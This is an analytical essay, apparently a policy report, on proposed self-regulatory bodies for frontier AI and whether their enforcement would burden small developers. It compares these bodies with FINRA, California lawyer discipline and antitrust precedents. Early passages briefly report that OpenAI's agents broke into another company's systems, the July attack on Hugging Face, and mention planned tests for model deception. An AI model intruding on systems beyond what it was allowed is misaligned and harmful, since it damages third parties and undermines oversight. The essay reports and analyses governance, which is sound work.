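American states have started to turn some of the promises into law. Tam describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and penalises them for failing to follow the frameworks they publish. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, which excludes most start-ups. The state therefore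 chose to concentrate on big companies, whereas a body that relies on complaints may unintentionally concentrate on small ones.

### Even treatment or greater visibility?

Scrutiny of AI developers has so far focused on the biggest companies, whereas small law practices and brokerages complain that enforcement falls more heavily on them. One good reason is that the biggest AI companies build the most capable models. An agent that can break into another company's systems needs more scrutiny than one that can't, and OpenAI's agents had just shown that they could.

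But the largest developers are also easier to watch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five leading developers have four serious incidents each in a year and half of these become public, while 50 small developers have 0.4 each and only one in 20 becomes public. Each group then has 20 incidents, but the public hears of ten at the leading developers and one at the small ones. A newspaper reader would conclude that nearly all the incidents happened at the leading developers, when only half did.

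In this example, the leading developers would still have ten times as many incidents per company, so it would make sense to inspect each of them more often. But the reader couldn't tell from the ten known cases how the small companies behaved. Public records of lawyer discipline have the same weakness, except that they probably omit misconduct at large firms.

A developer with 5,000 employees has more potential whistleblowers than one with 50, and an employee who reports a problem at the smaller company is easier to identify. In the Paris call, governments commit to offering secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. These channels should bring in more reports, but most will probably concern large companies.

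Customers and journalists add to the imbalance. Millions of people use OpenAI's products and notice problems with them, and a story about OpenAI attracts more readers than one about Domyn, an Italian developer that signed the Paris call. This can happen without anyone favouring small companies. But if only a lack of attention protects small developers, they could lose that protection quickly once one of their models caused a well-publicised accident.

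To show that small and large developers are treated evenly, we would need to compare how governments, customers and the press responded to similar lapses at a small developer and at OpenAI or Anthropic. The cases known so far don't allow this comparison, because the serious incidents all involve large developers. We also can't compare penalties, or tell whom the voluntary system would punish first, because it punishes nobody.

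Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so that incident would have become public even if OpenAI had not disclosed it. Anthropic's breaches came to light because the company disclosed them. If the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan relies on such disclosures, a small developer that doesn't test its systems will have nothing to disclose, and the body will learn most about the members that test hardest and report what they find.

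## Would an AI self-regulator fall harder on small developers?

Three plans appeared in 2026 for a self-regulatory body that would test AI models and hold developers to common standards. All three are based on FINRA. They differ most over government supervision, which the newest plan leaves out.

### What the three plans contain

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would set benchmarks, and any developer whose model scored high enough would become a "Frontier Lab". At first these labs would voluntarily submit models, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and of attempts at deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier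 model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. The body would encourage, but not require, labs to publish technical descriptions of their models and to vet key staff.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that independent members should hold a majority on the watchdog's board. He hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of 2026.

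*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) fills in much of what Hassabis leaves open, including enforcement. Under this design, Congress would require developers to join the SRO if they maintain a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Examiners would audit how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A member that disputed a finding would enter a settlement process that aims to fix the problem rather than punish the member. Formal hearings would be rare, and members could appeal to the SRO's board, then to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

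The third plan comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination on September 12, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

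Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, so large companies are not united behind the idea.

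李 also gives the fullest list of the planned body's tasks. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. At the end of September the body still had no chief executive, membership rules or published enforcement powers.

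| | Hassabis's plan | Thomas's design | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | Yes | Yes, built around CAISI | No |
| Who draws the line for coverage | The body itself | The supervisor | The body itself |
| Tests before release | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Compulsory | Outside testers, and perhaps the body |
| Reports | Labs encouraged to describe their models | Company safety officers alert the board to new risks | Common rules for reporting incidents |
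| Sanctions | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Extra tests or monitoring from the SRO, suspensions and large fines from the supervisor | Not announced |

Thomas's design is the furthest from taking effect because it needs an act of Congress. Tam notes that several bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits and incident reports have not yet become law.

### Founders, smaller members and outsiders

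The founders of a standards body write its first rules, and later members inherit them. Thomas accepts that each founding developer may need its own board seat for a transitional period. He also expects developers that take part early to gain an advantage, because the norms they set are likely to last. If a start-up joined three years later, the rules might already define a "release" or an "incident" in a way that suited Google's products.

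Smaller members would have to follow the same rules, but their influence would depend on how the body fills its board. In his April essay, Thomas proposed giving every member firm a seat. By July he preferred that members elect the industry's governors, partly because one seat per firm would make the board too big. He does not specify how to count the votes. With 4 large members and 8 small ones, small developers could win most of the industry seats if each firm had one vote, but they might win none if each firm's votes depended on its spending.

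The third group is developers who would have to meet the body's standards without being members, which in Thomas's design includes foreign companies. American cloud companies could offer a foreign developer's closed model only after the SRO had certified it, but the developer would have no vote and no seat. He argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese firm vote on American rules. Foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

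These are good reasons to keep a foreign company away from classified test results, but weaker reasons to deny it any say on ordinary rules. A Canadian developer could vote on a reporting deadline without seeing anything secret.

Makers of open-weight models are harder to regulate, because they have little reason to comply and anyone can run their models. Thomas would therefore make American companies responsible for the foreign open-weight models they deploy. A deployer could use only models on a government registry and would have to declare, under penalty, that it hadn't altered the model to weaken its safeguards. The supervisor could test models for the registry at public expense, but whoever resubmitted a failed model would pay for the new test. This would be government enforcement, because the supervisor rather than the SRO would set the rules for open-weight models. The deployer would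 have no part in the SRO.

The Standards Authority would also affect outsiders. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be assessed in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people worry that competitors, especially open-model developers, would have no say in writing the standards.

### Would small developers be covered at all?

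Most small developers might never deal with any of these bodies. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those of start-ups and universities. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all want regulation to focus on a small class of frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), although Amodei would give a federal agency the power to block a release. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants government to stay in charge, also limits its rival blueprint to a handful of well-resourced developers above 10²⁶ operations.

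A developer that the rules don't cover can't face a biased case under them. This is a major difference from brokerage, where even a two-person firm has to join FINRA.

The threshold would still cover some companies with few employees. Suppose a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A well-funded start-up with 40 employees could pay that. If the price of computing halved twice, the cost would fall to $35 million, and a fixed threshold would cover many more companies.

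If the threshold depended on test scores instead, a small developer whose models improved more slowly than the leaders' could remain exempt for years, because Hassabis wants the benchmarks updated regularly. But a small model that was unusually good at hacking might exceed the threshold even if it was cheap to train. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar choice in existing rules. American bills often set high thresholds, while the EU sets lower ones and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

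Whoever draws the line can favour some competitors over others. Thomas would have the supervisor draw it, because established developers would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage. Hassabis and the planners of the Standards Authority would leave it to the self-regulator.

Exemption could even hurt a small developer. Hassabis expects that the "Frontier Lab" label would carry prestige, and a bank choosing between two models might prefer the one that had passed the body's tests. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy only from companies that comply with the SRO's standards. A developer too small to be a member might then have to follow the rules to keep selling to the government.

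### A safety report three weeks late

Larkfield is a hypothetical AI developer with 40 employees and revenue of $10 million a year. It has trained one model large enough to make it a member of an SRO, which also includes a laboratory with revenue of $20 billion. Members must publish a safety report within 30 days of releasing a model. Both companies publish theirs three weeks late. No AI self-regulator has handled such a case, so every step that follows is an inference from other industries.

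**Detection.** Larkfield is probably less likely than the large laboratory to be caught missing a reporting deadline. Competitors and journalists would be waiting for the large laboratory's report, much as rivals and doctors watched the big companies under the drug-advertising codes, but few people would notice if Larkfield's were late. This advantage would disappear if the SRO's staff tracked deadlines themselves, much as Sweden's body checked advertisements itself.

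The staff write to both companies. The large laboratory's lawyers reply that the 30 days had not yet begun because the first month was only a research preview. At Larkfield, the engineer who was late with the report also has to answer the letter. In California, complaints against solo practitioners went to an investigator more than twice as often as complaints against lawyers in the largest firms. If skilled replies contributed to that gap, Larkfield's case is more likely to stay open than the laboratory's.

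**Choice of case.** The earlier ranking formula multiplies the chance of winning (p) by the harm (h) and divides by the cost of the case (c). Late publication costs little to prove, so the large laboratory is less protected here than a large brokerage would be in a dispute over thousands of sales. Suppose that the case against Larkfield has p = 0.95, h = 1 and c = 1. In the case against the large laboratory, its argument about the preview lowers p to 0.7 and raises c to 3, but many more people use its model, so h = 5. The case against the large laboratory scores 1.17, and the case against Larkfield scores 0.95. A body concerned only with harm and cost would pursue the large laboratory first.

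The order reverses if the cost of antagonising the large laboratory (L) exceeds about 0.7. If the laboratory's dues pay for 40 cases like Larkfield's, a 2% chance that it would resign over the charge is enough, because 2% of 40 is 0.8. This part of the inference is based on how voluntary membership works, not on any measured case. The danger would be greatest in a body like the Standards Authority, if it depends on its founders for money and they can leave. Thomas's design makes membership compulsory and funds the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power. That would reduce L but not eliminate it, because Google is one of those companies.

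**Settlement.** Larkfield would probably settle, as nearly all brokerages do with FINRA. The large laboratory might settle too, but it could afford to bargain over the wording and over whether the settlement named any individuals. The closest evidence is from the SEC, a government agency, which was more likely to charge only the company when the brokerage was large. Thomas suggests that employees who sign off on safety tests could need a licence from the SRO. If the SRO suspended the licence of Larkfield's only safety officer, Larkfield could not release another model until it found a replacement, whereas the large laboratory would have others on staff.

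**Sanction.** A flat fine of $100,000 would cost Larkfield 1% of its annual revenue and the large laboratory 0.0005%. The British drug code's charges had the same weakness because they ignored company size. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Extra testing could also be a heavy penalty for Larkfield, which has no other new model to sell while it waits.

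Like Alder Securities, Larkfield might stop after one appeal because of the legal bills. That appeal would go to a board that includes its competitors, although independent governors would outnumber them in Thomas's design. Publicity, however, would fall harder on the large laboratory, because its fine would make the news if the SRO announced it, while few people outside the industry would hear about Larkfield's.

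A small member is relatively safe from favouritism when the question is whether a report was late, because the date is a fact. There would be more room for favouritism in deciding whether a model had passed its safety tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and that test results carry uncertainty that developers don't report. The film ratings board favoured the big studios on a similar question of judgment.

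### Costs, rivals and the charge of a cartel

The best answer to the fear that the rules would crush small developers is that compliance would cost little compared with training a model. Thomas wrote in April that compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat" in AI, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. If compliance cost $5 million per new model, it would add 0.25% to the cost of a $2 billion training run and about 3.6% to the cost of a $140 million run, which would just meet his threshold. The smaller developer's burden would be about 14 times heavier in proportion, but neither company would give up on a model because of it.

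The argument doesn't extend to companies that deploy other people's models. A 40-person firm that adapts an open-weight model might spend $2 million a year on computing, and a $500,000 test would equal a quarter of that. Thomas's public registry would spare the firm the expense only if it already listed the model the firm wanted.

Thomas also expects members to want their rivals scrutinised. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some frontier firm will always gain from its enforcement. But OpenAI has more to gain from a case against Google than from one against Larkfield, and Larkfield might hesitate to accuse a company that rents it computing power. Large developers would then face complaints mainly from each other, which would help small ones.

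By the same reasoning, large developers have a motive to raise their rivals' costs by pressing for strict enforcement of rules that burden small competitors more. Kahn lists early supporters of Hassabis's plan, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. Support from the heads of large companies fits this theory, but they may simply be worried about the risks.

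Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI, has objected most directly. The Straits Times quotes its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, using the word "cartel", and Cohere has published his argument as *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has made a similar charge, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

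Cohere CEO Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that the risks of AI are real but that a small group of Silicon Valley companies shouldn't be in charge of safety (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry. He also thinks Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules should raise concern.

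Cohere has a commercial interest in this dispute. It releases open-weight models and signed an open letter supporting them, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Google and OpenAI signed too, so the letter doesn't clearly separate Cohere from the companies it criticises. But under Thomas's design Cohere would be a foreign company with no vote, so any of its models that needed certification would be subject to other companies' rules, as it objects.

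The part of the plans that the word "cartel" fits best is Hassabis's proposal to let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs. Competitors that agree to slow down are restricting supply, whatever their motive. But companies outside a cartel usually gain when its members hold back, and a slowdown that bound only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Cohere time to catch up. Cohere would lose if the members could impose their limits on outsiders, or if customers refused to buy from anyone without the body's approval.

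Antitrust law may also leave an unsupervised body too weak to punish anyone severely, just as it limited what the chemical industry's association could do to its members under Responsible Care. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety. Without one, a small developer that refused to follow the Standards Authority's rules might have more to fear from its customers than from the Authority's penalties.

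Many critics worry that an AI self-regulator would be too gentle with its members, which is a different complaint from Gomez's. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers who might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It adds that developers now decide, release by release, whether outsiders may examine their models. A self-regulator that relied on their permission would have another reason not to antagonise a large laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory.

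Both complaints could be right, since a lenient body could still bring its few cases against the members that are cheapest to pursue.

### Why bias would be hard to prove

Thomas expects an AI self-regulator to have perhaps a dozen members, and he counts this as an advantage. A fraudster can hide among the more than 3,000 firms that FINRA has to watch, while the public and the supervisor could follow a dozen developers closely. But a body with so few members would also bring too few cases to show much about whether it was biased against small developers.

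Suppose an AI self-regulator has 4 large members and 8 small ones, and its first three cases are against three different small members. Small developers would probably see a pattern, even though three members chosen at random would all be small about 25% of the time. There are 220 ways to choose three members out of twelve, and 56 of them include only small ones.

| Cases, each against a different member | Chance that all are against small members, with no bias | Chance if each small member is twice as likely to be picked as each large one |
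|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% (56 of 220) | 47% |
| 5 | 7% (56 of 792) | 22% |
| 6 | 3% (28 of 924) | 13% |

Researchers often treat a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard, small members could not prove bias until the body had brought cases against six of the eight and none of the large ones. The last column shows that this test would usually miss even a strongly biased body, because at least one of its first six cases would probably be against a large member. If the first three cases are all against small members, we should be somewhat more suspicious, since that is nearly twice as likely with the biased body as with the fair one, but it is far from conclusive.

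The calculation also assumes that all twelve members broke the rules equally often. If small developers published more reports late because they had nobody to write them, even a fair body would bring more cases against them. If each large member instead released five times as many models, and so had five times as many chances to be late, three cases against small members would be much more suspicious than the table suggests. With so few cases, researchers couldn't adjust for these differences as they did in the studies of lawyers.

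Small members would do better to look for a matching case. If Larkfield paid a fine for a report that was three weeks late, and the large laboratory received a private warning for the same delay, that comparison would be more persuasive than any of these percentages, but Larkfield could make it only if it knew about the warning.

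## What makes enforcement more even?

A self-regulator can treat small members unevenly at every stage of a case, and a safeguard at one stage does little to prevent this at the others. For example, a fair appeals process doesn't help a lawyer who settled because she couldn't afford to appeal. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few safeguards, mostly in California, and their results are more informative about race than about members' size.

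### Inspections on a schedule

Regular inspections make an enforcement body less dependent on complaints, so a large firm can't avoid scrutiny just by settling with unhappy clients. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies, inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 companies and at least every three years if they audit fewer. The board has legal powers and answers to the SEC, so its inspections are closer to government enforcement than to self-regulation.

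Inspections can be hard on small firms even when large firms face them more often. Two accounting professors, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, found that more than 600 small auditors left this market after the 2002 law, and that those who left tended to do worse work than those who stayed. The new system probably drove out some poor auditors whom the profession's earlier peer reviews had left in business. The expense of complying may have driven out some competent ones too.

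The main drawback is the staff time that inspections take. Suppose an inspection takes 60 hours at Alder Securities and 1,500 hours at a brokerage with 3,490 representatives. That is seven and a half hours per broker at Alder, compared with about 26 minutes at the large firm.

### California's reforms at intake

After the 2019 study of attorney discipline, the State Bar of California changed what its intake staff see, how it encourages lawyers to get counsel, and how it handles minor breaches. The Bar wanted to narrow racial gaps, but the changes could also help solo practitioners.

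In late 2020, the State Bar of California created an archive that hides old closed complaints from intake staff. The archive initially held nearly 400,000 cases, according to the Bar's *2020 Annual Discipline Report* (2021). Christopher Robertson, the Bar's adviser on reform, had suggested either destroying such records or locking them in an archive that staff could open only by applying in writing to a supervising attorney.

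The State Bar of California reports that archiving reduced the share of Black men with ten or more visible earlier complaints from 45% to 11%, and the share of Latino men from 37% to 11%. These shares presumably cover only lawyers who faced a new complaint, since the 2019 study found that 12% of all Black male attorneys had ten or more. After archiving, investigation rates fell for every group, though a racial gap remained.

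The archive hides real patterns as well as misleading ones. Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline* (2023) reports that the Bar has acknowledged it failed to stop Tom Girardi because its investigators concentrated on "low-hanging fruit", typically cases against solo and small-practice lawyers, and didn't draw on his long history of complaints.

The Bar could shield solo practitioners from trivial old complaints and still spot patterns if an intake officer judged each new complaint without seeing the old ones, while a colleague searched the archive for earlier complaints that made the same serious allegation, such as an unpaid settlement. Old complaints about unreturned phone calls would stay hidden. The California State Auditor recommended something close to this archive search in 2022, when it told the Bar to group allegations into general types so that staff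 could spot patterns.

The Bar's notices urging lawyers to get counsel achieved little. In 2019 only 14% of lawyers under investigation had counsel. The Bar tested a one-page flyer, with a link to a directory of defence lawyers, by sending it to a random half of the lawyers it was investigating. Davis Vanguard reports that every lawyer who faced a complaint was getting the flyer by 2022, but that representation among Asian and Latino respondents peaked in 2021, at 28% and 26% respectively, and fell below its 2018 level by the end of 2023.

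Unlike a flyer, a program of appointed counsel could help a lawyer who already knows she needs counsel but can't pay for it. The State Bar of California's *Ad Hoc Commission on the Discipline System* lists that proposal as on hold for lack of funding. If 35% of the 17,635 complaints in the year to June 2025 reached an investigator and the Bar spent $2,000 on counsel for each of those, the program would cost about $12 million, roughly a sixth of what the Bar budgeted for its prosecutors and court in 2021. Robertson suggested a cheaper option, a roster of defence lawyers who would each give a free one-hour consultation.

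In July 2024, the Bar's trustees also adopted a new method of billing disciplined lawyers for the cost of their cases, after a commission recommended that lawyers not pay a penalty for going to trial. The change could matter to small practices as much as free advice does, because a lawyer who fears the bill may settle a case she could win.

### Alternatives to prosecution

Under a diversion program, a lawyer accused of a minor breach avoids discipline by meeting conditions such as training. About 35 American jurisdictions had one by 2023, according to the State Bar of California's *Recommendations for Codifying a Formal Disciplinary Diversion Program*. California started a pilot in October 2023 and widened it in January 2025 to cover more breaches, including trust-account overdrafts that did no significant harm.

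In the year to June 2025, 558 respondents completed diversion, and by the end of that period 21 attorneys had failed to meet their conditions. The number of lawyers the Bar disciplined fell from 229 to 154. Prosecutors filed 13 overdraft cases in the State Bar Court, down from 50 a year earlier. Banks also reported fewer overdrafts, which the Bar thinks is probably due to its record-keeping training and its new reporting rules for trust accounts.

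The fall in overdraft cases probably helps solo practitioners more than any other change. Robertson also suggested letting lawyers keep a cushion of their own money in the account, which would prevent some overdrafts. The California State Auditor, however, worried that the Bar was too lenient, and wanted it to stop closing small overdraft cases as trivial when the lawyer had an earlier one.

Diversion could still favour large firms. Eligibility depends partly on a lawyer's complaint history, so a solo practitioner with several groundless complaints might be refused while a large-firm lawyer who committed the same breach is accepted. Diversion is also confidential, so clients can't learn about the breach. *They Don't Know What They Don't Know*, a study of diversion for lawyers, notes that the rate of reoffending afterwards is largely unknown. California's legislature has asked the Bar to report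 that rate by April 2027, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*.

Another program deals with disputes before they become complaints. The Bar piloted the Attorney-Client Bridge Program in March 2024 and made it permanent in 2025. The Daily Journal describes it as a way to sort out problems such as unreturned calls or a delay in handing over files. A large firm can already do this by having a partner phone the client. The program gives a solo practitioner something similar, though it could also keep a pattern of neglect out of the Bar's disciplinary records.

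### Did the gap narrow in California?

The Bar's second study found that, after adjusting for differences between attorneys, racial gaps in disbarment had nearly disappeared, but Black and Latino men were still more likely than white men to get probation. In the year to June 2025, Latino attorneys were 6% of active attorneys and 14% of those disciplined, although that 14% was only 21 people.

It is unknown whether the gap by practice size narrowed, because the two studies measured different outcomes. The 2019 analysis compared how often solo practitioners and other lawyers got probation, while the later study compared how often complaints led to an investigation.

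Even the later finding can sound alarming or mild, depending on who describes it. Davis Vanguard stressed the contrast between solo practitioners and the largest firms, while the State Bar of California says only that solo practitioners, in-house counsel and smaller firms had investigation rates slightly above the average of about 35%. The Bar says it will study practice setting further.

### Guidelines and fines

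Written sanction guidelines set a range of penalties for each violation and list what can raise or lower them. They help a small member most if she has no lawyer, because she can see whether the penalty she is offered is normal. FINRA sets separate ranges by firm size in its guidelines and tells hearing panels to consider a genuine inability to pay. The effect of these guidelines on the gap between small and large firms is unknown.

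Strict guidelines can also preserve old bias. If each earlier offence automatically raises the next penalty, a lawyer whom the Bar watched too closely ten years ago gets a harsher penalty for a new offence today. California's commission asked the Bar to consider giving judges more discretion over these increases, and the trustees amended the relevant standard from January 2025. The added discretion may help lawyers with good counsel more than those without, though.

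Scaling fines to revenue seems to address the complaint that large firms barely notice their penalties. Suppose Alder Securities and a large brokerage each make one unsuitable sale.

| | Alder Securities | Large brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Annual profit | $40,000 | $300 million |
| Flat fine | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Flat fine as a share of annual profit | 100% | 0.013% |
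| Fine of 1% of revenue | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Revenue-based fine as a share of annual profit | 50% | 6.7% |

The revenue-based fine is far more even, although it still burdens Alder more because her profit margin is thin. But $20 million is an absurd fine for one bad sale. A body could avoid that by basing the fine on the revenue of the branch or product line responsible, or by capping it at some multiple of the harm.

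There is also an economic argument for the flat fine. A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than it would gain by breaking the rule. If the sale earns either firm $10,000 and the chance of getting caught is 25%, any fine above $40,000 should deter both of them, whatever their revenue.

This argument fails if large firms are harder to catch. If the large brokerage's chance of getting caught is only 12.5%, its fine has to exceed $80,000. The argument also depends on someone at the large firm noticing a $40,000 fine and changing what the branch does, which seems optimistic.

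Revenue is a particularly poor basis for fines on AI start-ups. A developer might have $1 million in revenue and $500 million from investors. A fine of 3% of revenue would cost it $30,000, which could be much less than the cost of a day of training. For such a company, spending on computing would be a better basis.

### Board seats and published figures

Small firms elect three of FINRA's governors, mid-size firms elect one and large firms elect three. That gives small firms one seat for every 944 firms and large firms one for every 52. But small firms have more seats per representative, with one for about every 20,000, compared with one for about every 180,000 at large firms.

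These governors can argue about rules, budgets and priorities, but they don't choose whom FINRA charges. FINRA also reserves places for small firms on the National Adjudicatory Council, which is more involved in individual cases but has no direct say in the settlements that end most of them. The reserved seats therefore protect small firms more from bad rules than from biased investigations.

Giving members seats on the board has a drawback, because governors from the industry may protect firms like their own from deserved cases. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones. California's State Bar doesn't go as far. Its board has seven attorneys and six members of the public, and lawyers elect none of them. An independent majority makes it harder for a large member to block a case, but it relies on what staff choose to tell it. It also doesn't guarantee even treatment,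 as the film ratings board showed.

Publishing case figures by member size would let outsiders check the staff's choices, and it would take little work for a body that already knows how big its members are. Leslie Levin, a law professor who studies lawyer discipline, told Law360 that state bars "just don't have the data" to test for racial disparities, but size should be easier to record than race.

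The figures would have to cover every stage of the disciplinary process, including cases that ended in a private letter. California's annual report now breaks discipline down by race and gender, but its main tables don't include practice size.

### Appeals and second looks

An appeal to an outside supervisor, such as the SEC for FINRA, can correct a penalty that is too harsh. This helps only members who can afford to take their case that far, and it can't correct leniency, because a large firm won't appeal a decision to drop its case.

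Complainants can sometimes challenge leniency. When the State Bar of California closes a case, the complainant can ask a separate unit to review it, and then petition the state's Supreme Court. In 2020 the unit completed 966 reviews and recommended reopening about 3% of the cases, a third of those because of new information. The court considered 109 petitions and granted none. The low rate may mean that the Bar closes nearly all its cases correctly. It may also mean that the reviews are not very thorough, since the state auditor found in 2022 that the Bar had closed several cases too soon.

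Clients who have accepted money to withdraw a complaint are unlikely to ask for a review, so somebody else has to check those files. The Bar already has an outsider review a sample of closed cases twice a year. The auditor recommended that this reviewer start choosing the cases and stop reporting to the Bar's managers. A reviewer who chose the sample could pick closed complaints that made the same allegation against large practices and against small ones.

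### What US antitrust law requires

Competitors who jointly discipline or shut out another competitor may break antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two nonmember brokerages in Texas. It gave their owner, Harold Silver, no notice and refused to tell him why.

The Supreme Court held that a joint refusal like this would normally be illegal. Federal law required exchanges to police themselves, which could excuse some restraints, but only as far as necessary to make that law work. The exchange couldn't use this excuse because it had given Silver no notice, no reasons and no chance to reply. The Court thought a hearing would itself discourage anticompetitive behaviour and let a later court check whether the stated reason was genuine.

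*Silver* doesn't entitle members of every private body to a hearing. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court held that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member wasn't illegal merely because the member got no hearing. The Court would condemn such an expulsion almost automatically only if the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Otherwise the expelled firm would have to show actual harm to competition.

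In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), practising dentists controlled a state agency that had sent at least 47 official letters telling people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists also sold. The board claimed states' immunity from antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled that a board has this immunity only under active state supervision if a controlling number of its decision-makers compete in the market it regulates. The supervisor must review the substance of decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in that market.

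This ruling doesn't directly govern a private AI body, which would have no state immunity to lose. Under *Northwest Wholesale*, such a body would face the greatest risk if cloud companies or large customers agreed to refuse any model it hadn't approved. Publishing a grade and letting each customer decide would be much safer. If Congress created an antitrust exception for an AI self-regulator, as Thomas wants, the Court's description of active supervision would be a good test for the supervisor.

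Antitrust law offers less to a member who was fined more than its rival. One unfair fine usually leaves competition intact, so the member may have no antitrust claim. A lawsuit is also slow and expensive, although a lawyer may take the case without upfront payment because a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. The threat of lawsuits can also make a self-regulatory body afraid to discipline anyone.

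### Lighter duties or lighter enforcement

A body that worries about small members can set easier rules for them or overlook their breaches of the common rules. Suppose the AI self-regulator gives members with fewer than 100 employees 60 days to publish a safety report and everyone else 30. Larkfield, the 40-person developer from the earlier example, complies if it publishes after 51 days. If the deadline is 30 days for everyone, Larkfield has broken the rule even if staff let it off.

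The lighter duty is better than leniency for Larkfield and its customers. Everyone can see it, rivals can object to it before the body adopts it, and it applies to every company of that size. Leniency depends on a member of staff who may leave or change her mind, and it gives her power over Larkfield. Leniency also makes the enforcement record useless for judging whether the body is fair.

The objection is that a small developer can still cause large harm. Some harms grow with the number of users, so a false medical answer does less damage if the model has 10,000 users than if it has 100 million. Others depend on what the model can do, so a stolen model that is good at hacking is just as dangerous if 40 people built it as if 4,000 did.

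A body should therefore lighten the duties that mainly produce paperwork for small members, such as rules on the length and timing of reports, but require the same tests and protection against theft for equally capable models. If a small developer can't afford a test, the body could pay for it from members' dues. Large members would object to subsidising a competitor, but they would also suffer if that competitor caused an accident.

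### Safeguards for a dozen AI developers

A body with a dozen members would bring so few cases that published statistics would hardly ever reveal bias. Some of the other safeguards would be easier to run than they are in California or at FINRA. The body could inspect every member after each major release, so it would not have to choose whom to inspect. A reviewer could read every closed file, whereas California's reviewer has to sample from more than 20,000 a year. The body could also afford a lawyer to advise small members.

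In a large profession, statistics can show whether enforcement is even. In a smaller field, the body could show this by publishing its reasons. For each case, it would state what the member did, which rule applied, what it decided and how similar cases had ended. It would have to do the same when it dropped a case or sent a warning, because a small member needs those decisions to compare with its own case.

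Publishing a full account of a security failure could help an attacker, and members might report fewer of their own incidents if they expected the body to publish them. The body could delay publication until the member had fixed the problem, or leave out technical details and give the full version to the supervisor. Leaving out the member's name would achieve little, since the other eleven members could probably guess it.

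The large laboratory argued that a research preview didn't trigger the deadline for its safety report. If staff accept that argument in a private letter, only the laboratory benefits. A requirement to publish the arguments they accept would let Larkfield use the same one the next time it is late, without paying a lawyer to come up with it. Staff might also be slower to accept a weak argument if they knew every other member would read it.
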